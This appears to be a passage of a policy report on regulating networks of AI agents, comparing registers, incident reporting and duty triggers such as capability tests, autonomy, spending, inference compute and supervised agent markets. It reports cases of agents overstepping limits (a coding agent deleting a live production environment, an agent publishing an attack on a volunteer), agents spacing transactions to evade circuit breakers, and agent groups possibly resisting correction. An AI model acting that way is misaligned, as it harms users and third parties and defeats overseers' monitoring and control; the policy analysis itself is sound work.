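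### Registering an agent, an operator or a network

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-tier register of individual agents, proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give each agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record the agent's function, the party responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. The standard tier would come with legal protections, which would give companies a reason to choose it.

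Such a register is practical for products but not for instances. If each of the bank's 10,000 clients asks for one report a day, and each report needs a new instance of all four agents, the bank creates 40,000 instances a day, or 14.6 million a year. Most of them exist for a few minutes. A public authority would gain little from a list of them, but the bank could keep one and produce the relevant entries after an accident.

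An *operator* is easier to register, because a company has a name, an address and assets, and it lasts longer than its agents. Registering operators also prevents one person from posing as many. Chan and colleagues cite a man who allegedly took millions of dollars from Spotify by streaming synthetic music through fake accounts. A register of agents without verified owners might have listed him as thousands of independent listeners. *How to Count AIs* (2026) combines the two approaches in a public register of "A-corps", legal entities that would connect the actions of AI agents to known people. States already register companies and could extend those registers to A-corps.

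An entry for a network would have to list its members, their connections and who is responsible for keeping the list up to date. The bank could provide this for a system it runs alone, and probably for a contracted chain too. In an open network, the entry would be out of date as soon as Agent A hired another agent.

A regulator might instead look for groups of agents that keep working together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring message patterns between agents for stable, closely connected groups, which could become the "intelligence cores" of a larger network. The regulator could then require the group's main operators to register it. But the regulator would first need message records from many companies to find the group, so registration cannot replace record-keeping.

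### Rules and standards so far

No law yet appears to require anyone to register an agent network as such. The closest rule in the EU is the AI Act's register of high-risk systems. If the Commission adopts its draft guidelines on complex systems, a bank whose four agents jointly decide on loans would presumably register them as one system. But *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the register does not cover agents outside Annex III, which are "probably the majority". The register also doesn't cover the data a system acts on and has no way to ensure that the system behaves as its entry describes.

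In the United States, New York's disclosure statements for large frontier developers come closest, but companies that only orchestrate other developers' models need not file them. The country had no federal law on AI identity in April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on voluntary standards. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on the subject, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. These projects could produce a common format for identifiers, but neither requires anyone to use one.

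China relies on attributing AI output to its source and on registering services. An authority can use a register to find out which company offers a product, but the register would not normally show which other agents the product worked with on a particular day.

Singapore has the most specific guidance. In October 2025 its Cyber Security Agency published an addendum on securing agents, which lists identity spoofing as a threat. The addendum calls on organisations to keep a register of trusted agents, check agents' identities with short-lived credentials, and stop agents from passing their permissions to other agents without explicit authorisation. The bank could follow this by keeping its own list of agents that Agent A may hire, but the network would then no longer be fully open.

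Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched a separate document, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in January and issued version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Neither document sets up a public register of networks.

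### Failures that appear in no report

A register shows who was involved in an incident, but a regulator also has to learn that the incident happened. The AI Act splits incident reporting the way it splits supervision. Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55, and providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities under Article 73.

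Suppose two companies' AI systems help to run an electricity grid. One shifts demand between regions, and the other adjusts the output of power stations. Each reacts to the other's last change, the swings grow, and a city loses power. This is a serious incident under the AI Act, but a provider has to report it only after finding that its own system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Each company's logs show that its system followed its specification and responded sensibly to an outside change, so both companies may conclude that the cause lay elsewhere. Even if both report, each can describe only its own system's part in the incident. If one system runs on a model with systemic risk, that model's developer would send a third report to a different authority.

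The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 do little to solve this problem. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft treats an incident as a single event caused by a single system. They want the guidelines to state that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems, and to cover harm that builds up over many events and non-physical harm, such as damage to public debate. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents confidentially.

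Their examples support some of these changes better than others. In Germany, petrol stations' pricing programs reacted to one another and raised prices without anyone agreeing to it. No single provider would have had an obvious failure to report. But Nugteren thinks competition law may be a better way to deal with collusion between agents, and a safety authority would have little expertise in petrol prices. A state-linked attacker also used Anthropic's Claude for a large cyberattack by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks. That attack shows why reports should cover a series of events, but it is weaker evidence about interaction between providers because the agents ran on one company's model.

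Nugteren proposes that the Commission and the AI Office set out when providers must investigate an incident together, the minimum information they must share, and who coordinates cross-border investigations. She wants voluntary pilots before any of this becomes binding. She would also let researchers, users and civil society groups report suspected incidents, as long as they provide some evidence.

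Accepting reports from outsiders is probably the most useful of these changes. Outsiders, not OpenAI, first reported both the agents on DseWiki and the July attack on Hugging Face. Under the proposal in the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, agents could also file reports about other agents they meet. These reports could reveal problems with agents on private machines, which no AI company can monitor. But an agent can write thousands of convincing false reports, which could overwhelm the authority. The authority might therefore have to verify who is responsible for each report.

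Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote in January 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, and expected the guidelines to take effect that August. Their objections are to the draft and apply to a final version only if the Commission keeps the same approach. Nugteren, writing after the Commission issued its other drafts in May 2026, still found that the draft on Article 73 gave outsiders no way to submit reports.

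### Privacy, cost and agents without IDs

An ID that stays with an agent for months would work like a tracking cookie. If the client's assistant shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a political website and a bank, anyone who combines their records can learn a great deal about her. Advertisers could try to influence her agent, and a government could force the company that issued the ID to reveal her name. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. Issuing a new ID for every session would protect her better, but the services could no longer recognise an agent that had caused trouble the day before. A reasonable compromise is to let only an intermediary connect the sessions, though a break-in there would expose all its users.

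The costs are uncertain. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to judge whether identity systems for agents would be practical on a large scale, and listed expense, integration with existing systems and tampering as problems. Small operators would need a cheap way to get IDs. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues suggests copying Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the issuing of certificates for secure websites. Storing detailed logs could cost more than issuing IDs, so Nugteren would tie the level of detail and the storage period to the risk.

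Agents that exist for only a few minutes are manageable if the operator must keep records. The bank can delete an agent and keep its ID and messages, just as it keeps records of closed accounts. Copies are harder to deal with because a user can paste the contents of one session into a new one, and the new instance will carry on the work without any recorded link to the old. The company could search its customers' sessions for similar text, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive enough to reserve for high-stakes uses.

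Operators who refuse to register are the most serious difficulty. Inspectors can look for large clusters of chips because they are physical objects, but an agent can run on rented machines under a false name. Criminals can also borrow or steal honest operators' IDs, and an investigator who trusted an ID too much might accuse the wrong person, so Chan and colleagues do not think an ID should be the only evidence in an investigation.

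ID schemes for agents would rely on the services that agents need. A bank could require an ID for large transfers, and a telephone company could require one before connecting calls. Other services could stay open to agents without IDs but limit how many requests they make. This would affect criminals too, because scams depend on telephones and bank accounts. But services would have to tell agents from people and ordinary programs, and the usual tests for this are unreliable, so agents that can pass as people would not need an ID.

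Services should also be careful about treating an ID as a mark of quality, because dishonest operators have the most to gain from a badge that is easy to get. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study, cited in the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

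## Duties triggered by systems, capabilities or companies

A register can show who runs an agent, but lawmakers must also decide what triggers that operator's duty to test or restrict it. Under the frontier rules the trigger is usually training compute, which does not change when a company combines existing models into a more capable system. Duties could instead begin when a system shows a dangerous ability, acts with enough independence or uses enough inference compute. They could also begin when a company spends enough on AI, or when an agent enters a market where agents sell services to one another.

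*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should receive scrutiny and what can be measured in practice. Most alternatives to training compute are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure.

### Capability: when a system passes a dangerous test

The largest developers already use capability thresholds in their own policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which all call for stronger security and tighter control of releases once a model reaches a defined capability level. A law could do the same. An evaluator would test whether a system can, for example, find and exploit an unknown software flaw. If the system succeeded often enough, its provider would have to restrict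 access, protect it from theft and report to a regulator.

Such a test can treat the investment bank's four agents as one system, whatever compute went into their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) moves toward this by defining frontier AI to include systems as well as models. To qualify, a model or system must be no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. This definition would exclude a group of small models that could do one dangerous thing and little else. The paper warns that some systems may have dangerous abilities despite poor general scores, so a capability trigger needs tests for specific dangers.

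A test result can trigger duties only if somebody runs the test, so the duty to test needs its own trigger. If the law required everyone to test, a start-up that connected two models to answer customers' emails would need a biosecurity evaluation, but if testing were voluntary, a company could avoid the duties by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call such incentives perverse, because the public depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about dangerous capabilities. They add that these capabilities will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

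Lawmakers can avoid this circularity by tying the duty to test to something that can be known before testing. The EU uses training compute for single models. For an assembled system, lawmakers might use access to certain tools, such as permission to run programs on other people's computers. A public body could also do the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates some models before release, but Ansari notes that it does so by agreement with the developers and has no legal power to insist. A public body would also have to know that a system existed, which is much harder for a bank's internal agents than for a famous chatbot.

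Somebody must then choose which configuration to test. A legal pass mark of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have put GPT-6 Astra on either side of the line, depending on the scaffold. An assembled system has many more variants. Suppose the bank can choose among three models for each of its four agents, give each agent one of two sets of tools, and use either of two orchestrating programs. This makes

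(3 × 2)^4 × 2 = 2,592 configurations

Each configuration takes many attempts to test. If the duties apply to any system that succeeds in at least 10 per cent of attempts, a system exactly at that level would still have nearly a 5 per cent chance of failing 29 independent attempts in a row. An evaluator who wanted to be about 95 per cent sure of catching it would therefore need 29 attempts per configuration, or about 75,000 in total. A workable rule would cover the configuration the bank actually uses and the most capable one that a competent evaluator can build in a fixed time. The bank would have to repeat the test after a major change, and the law would have to define "major".

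Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes that governments be able to halt dangerous AI development, therefore keeps compute as the main trigger and uses capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. Unknown dangers are a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but tests can still be useful as a second trigger even if they miss some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a narrow version, under which duties would apply to any developer whose system clearly shows a highly dangerous capability. The rules would then at least cover a small company after an outsider had demonstrated the danger.

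### Autonomy: when an agent acts on its own

According to a policy brief by CERNAI (2026), the AI Act's focus on a system's intended purpose suits a tool better than an agent that chains together actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents can do damage outside the purposes listed in Annex III, which include neither writing software nor publishing insults. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage in part of the company's cloud service. Two months later, an agent built with OpenClaw software wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project.

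Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo proposed a "Risk Jump" in a 2025 paper for the University of Bologna. As Nugteren describes it, a highly autonomous system would automatically become high-risk, whatever its field. Its provider would then have to manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, has similarly argued that agents' ability to act alone, use tools and coordinate may justify adding them to Annex III. Nugteren thinks the idea deserves serious consideration even if the Commission adopts its draft rule on complex systems, because that rule groups agents only when they serve a purpose already in Annex III.

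The Commission may have less power to make these changes than the proposals imply. Article 7 allows it to add high-risk uses by delegated act, but in the Act's 2024 text those uses must fall within the areas Annex III already covers. A trigger that applied in every field would therefore probably require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

It is also unclear what to measure. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy", arguing that autonomy has no levels. On this view, agents differ from ordinary models in structure, because an ordinary model answers once while an agent repeatedly reasons, acts and observes the result. A regulator could easily check for such a loop, but using it as the test would make almost every agent, including one that looks up train times, high-risk.

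Nugteren would instead consider an agent's initiative together with its tools. An agent that acts only when prompted has little initiative, while one that starts new actions long after the original instruction has a lot. An agent that can only query a search engine is also very different from one with access to financial systems. This approach is more useful because whether an agent runs in a loop is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. The European Commission can already weigh a model's autonomy and tools in a similar way when it decides whether to designate the model.

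Each agent's initiative is a misleading measure inside a network, though. The bank's Agents C and D act only when Agent A sends them a request, and Agent A acts only when a client asks for a report. Each agent looks passive, yet one request may set off hundreds of actions that no person has approved. In an open network, every stranger's agent may also act only on request. The regulator would have to measure the group's initiative, but often nobody can see the whole group.

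An agent's autonomy can also change after a sale. If a customer switches off the setting that requires approval before each payment, the agent becomes more autonomous even though its provider has changed nothing. The law would have to make the customer responsible for that choice, or treat every agent with such a setting as fully autonomous.

A broad trigger can cover many ordinary business activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An autonomy trigger that doesn't limit the kind of tools could have similar results.

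### Company size: when a developer spends enough

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to the company. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published their proposal in July 2025, and they wrote it before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the revenue conditions in the state laws, the clause doesn't require the company to have trained a model above a compute threshold. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

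Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. Under a compute threshold, lawmakers must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They must also decide whether the rules for a large model should apply to a small one if the large model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train the small one. Under a spending trigger, the duties don't depend on these decisions.

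The regulator also doesn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer could report on any dangerous abilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before a major decision, such as building existing models into a new system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial regulation. Regulators supervise banks as institutions because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. They approve drugs individually, since a drug doesn't normally change after it leaves the factory.

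This approach suits an agent network that a large developer runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that "dozens or hundreds of mini models running in parallel" are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. They imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. The danger comes from using them together. A rule that applies to the company could require it to assess the combination, even if the weaker model was far below any compute threshold.

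The proposal leaves open which duties companies would have. The lightest version would require a company to publish information about its riskiest activities. A stricter version might require it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to hire independent auditors for dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspections.

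A spending trigger misses networks of small firms. If a hundred start-ups each spend $20 million a year on AI research and their agents work together, they spend $2 billion in total, but none of them is covered. The trigger would probably miss the investment bank too, because the sample definition applies to work intended to "develop or train" models. A company could spend billions on running and orchestrating other developers' models and arguably remain outside that definition.

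Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to be able to handle a large developer that splits its spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already has tests for common control, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. With so few firms at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would also be easy to notice. But the hundred start-ups are independent, so regulators could not use these tools to treat them as one company.

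The proposal acknowledges this weakness, saying it has no "very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to systems well behind the frontier. It suggests that a separate set of company rules might work if the dangerous systems came from a manageable number of firms, but expresses doubt that this would last. In its view, strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. It expresses more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

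The US executive branch is considering another company-based approach, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. All frontier developers would be subject to an industry body whose rules had the force of law, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would stifle development. Because its members would be frontier developers, the body would leave out the same small firms.

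### Inference: when a system uses enough compute

An inference trigger would start the duties when a customer or system used more than a set amount of compute in a given period. Companies that run models for customers could measure this, since they already count tokens for billing.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reviews the technology for governing inference but does not propose a particular threshold. It covers 20 mechanisms, of which six monitor use, seven verify what happened and seven enforce limits. Fifteen rely on commercial technology already in use, including token counts, account identities, request limits and the ability to suspend a customer. Anthropic, for instance, limits its lowest tier of customers to 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier to 4,000. Two more mechanisms could be ready in two or three years. Another two need longer research, including a cryptographic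 proof that a particular model produced a particular output, which takes far too much computation for the largest models. The last, measuring the energy behind each request, is still speculative.

The ratings are a useful survey but not an expert consensus, because Ansari made them all alone, mostly from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second rater checked seven of the 20, chosen at random, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The ratings show only that the basic technology exists. For example, developers can publish the results of capability tests, but none of the companies reviewed signs them in a way that would let an outsider detect tampering.

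Ansari also rates the 20 mechanisms against those who might try to defeat them, and finds 13 adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against the most capable users. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, three are partly effective and the other 17 are inadequate. Nearly all the mechanisms depend on the server operator being honest, and a government that runs its own servers can falsify the records. This is a serious problem for an international treaty, but less serious for a domestic rule that covers a bank renting models from a commercial provider.

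Even with honest records, total inference compute is a poor sign of danger. Suppose each of the bank's 10,000 clients requests one report a day, and each of the four agents uses 10^15 FLOP on it. In 30 days the app uses

10,000 × 4 × 10^15 × 30 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

An attacker who makes a thousand attempts to exploit a software flaw, at 10^15 FLOP each, uses 10^18 FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of the bank's total. A threshold low enough to cover the attacker would also cover almost every business with a popular AI product.

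Counting compute per task would be fairer, but someone would have to identify which requests belonged to the same task, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. If the bank's four agents run with four different providers, each provider sees only a fraction of the work. Ansari adds that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling, so an inference threshold would go out of date as training thresholds do. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy more than checking training runs does, and nobody counts the requests to an open-weight model on a private machine.

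Inference controls are probably more useful for carrying out duties than for deciding who has them. Once a regulator has identified a dangerous system, a provider can limit its requests, preserve its records or suspend it.

### Market rules: when an agent starts trading

Tomašev and colleagues would attach duties to the market in which agents deal with one another, and an agent's entry into that market would trigger them. Agents would trade in a controlled environment with limited, monitored connections to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure.

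To enter, an agent would need an identified owner and would have to meet minimum standards, such as resisting malicious messages from other agents and letting authorised overseers stop it. It would register a role, such as "data analyst", and receive only the tools and data that role required. An agent that executes code would have to go through a monitored gateway to contact an agent that controls data. If the bank's app had worked like this, Agent D might not have been able to delete the client's photographs.

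Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when monitoring software detected warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of the computing resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The software might first charge more for each transaction or limit the fastest agents. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity until somebody identified the cause. A group's resource use and its success on test problems could also trigger limits on its capability, so this is the only one of the five approaches designed to act on a network as a whole.

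Tomašev and colleagues propose giving several independent bodies of trained people the power to investigate and intervene, with help from automated tools. They also want to prevent any agent, owner or orchestrator from accumulating too much power or compute. Those that tried would face extra inspections and perhaps a tax. This is partly to stop a group of agents from becoming strong enough to resist correction.

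Safety checks would make agents slower and more expensive, so careless operators could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let operators charge more for certified agents. This would work only if customers valued the certificates, and a customer who wants a cheap financial summary may not.

They also acknowledge that advanced agents would probably learn to stay just below a fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions to avoid a circuit breaker. They propose keeping the limits secret and changing them. This is reasonable for deciding when to inspect or briefly pause an agent, but a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for breaking a secret rule.

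The controlled environment would also leak. Agents are economically useful because they can affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so could also let harm out. People approving important actions might receive far more requests than they could read. Whoever controlled the market's central systems could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people or a sufficiently capable group of agents might do so.

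A more immediate problem is that agents can already deal with one another through open protocols, so the operator of a controlled market could supervise only those that chose to join. Careless agents would have the least reason to join. A government could require banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses to hire agents only from supervised markets. Someone would then be responsible for at least the agents' dealings with those businesses, but many of the necessary tools do not exist yet.

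### The five triggers compared

| Trigger | Single-operator system | Contracted chain | Open network | Cost to small developers | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Good, if another rule says who must test | Good, if suppliers allow tests of the whole | Poor: no fixed system to test | High if all must test, low with a first filter | Difficult: results depend on the configuration |
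| Autonomy and tools | Good: the operator sets the permissions | Fair: the assembler must answer for the whole | Poor: each agent may look passive | High, unless limited to sensitive tools | Permissions are easy to check, initiative is not |
| Company spending | Good for the largest developers only | Poor if the firms are small | Poor | None below the threshold | Easy: few companies, and they keep accounts |
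| Inference compute | Fair, if one provider runs all the models | Poor: each provider sees a part | Poor | Low for measurement, higher for popular products | Fair with commercial providers, very difficult on private machines |
| Market entry | Little effect unless the agents trade with others | Good, if suppliers sell through the market | Good inside the market, none outside | Certification and perhaps insurance | Unproven: depends on who must use the market |

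Duties triggered by companies are the easiest to enforce, but they do the least to limit capability spread among small firms. Only market rules would do much to limit capability spread across the open network, and they are the least developed.

### One more trigger, or no more rules?

None of the five can replace training compute as an early, inexpensive filter for single models. Filtering by compute also places little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

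*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute is a weaker guide to a model's capability than it was when larger pre-training runs were the main source of progress. Compute is also harder to verify in practice than in principle. Ansari's April 2026 paper on hardware found that regulators relied on figures reported by the companies and had no independent technical means of checking them. Still, compute is worth keeping as a filter because it picks out most of the strongest single models before release.

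A second trigger could then cover assembled systems that pass through the filter. It would probably work best if it combined tool access with a capability test. For example, a company that lets a group of agents run programs on outsiders' computers would have to test the group it uses for hacking skills. It would face heavier duties only if the group did well. The bank would have no new duties for agents that write reports, but it would have to test them before letting them probe another company's network. This rule avoids the circularity because anyone can check an agent's permissions without running a test. It also exempts most small developers.

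The rule would also have gaps. It would miss a system that only gives dangerous advice, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because that system needs no special tools. Criminals would ignore the rule, and in an open network there may be no company that chose the group of agents. Company rules could be added for the largest developers, whose internal networks may be dangerous before the companies sell anything.

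One argument against any further trigger is that existing rules could be clarified instead. Gardhouse and Oueslati would close the gaps for agents mainly through technical standards and guidance from the AI Office. Developers of systemic-risk models still do not know whether they are responsible for harm that arises between agents when no single output is harmful, or what they must do about it. Settling that would be quicker than passing a new law. A second argument is that officials with technical skills are scarce, as Ball and Ramakrishnan stress, and a rule that covers thousands of harmless products leaves them less time for the dangerous ones.

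There is also little evidence so far that the danger is common, so lawmakers could wait for more evidence or for compliance to become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, whom Ansari cites, suggest bringing rules into force only once AI can automate enough of the compliance work to make the cost acceptable. But waiting is risky because one hazardous skill is enough for a network to do serious damage. A narrow trigger would also cost little if few systems met it.

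Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is sceptical of traditional regulation for the global race to develop more capable AI. One main reason is that verifying compliance is fundamentally different from verifying it for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. But he considers domestic rules on AI use broadly feasible, and a duty on the bank to test its own agents is much closer to these. An authority can inspect the bank's contracts, permissions and logs without finding a secret training run abroad.
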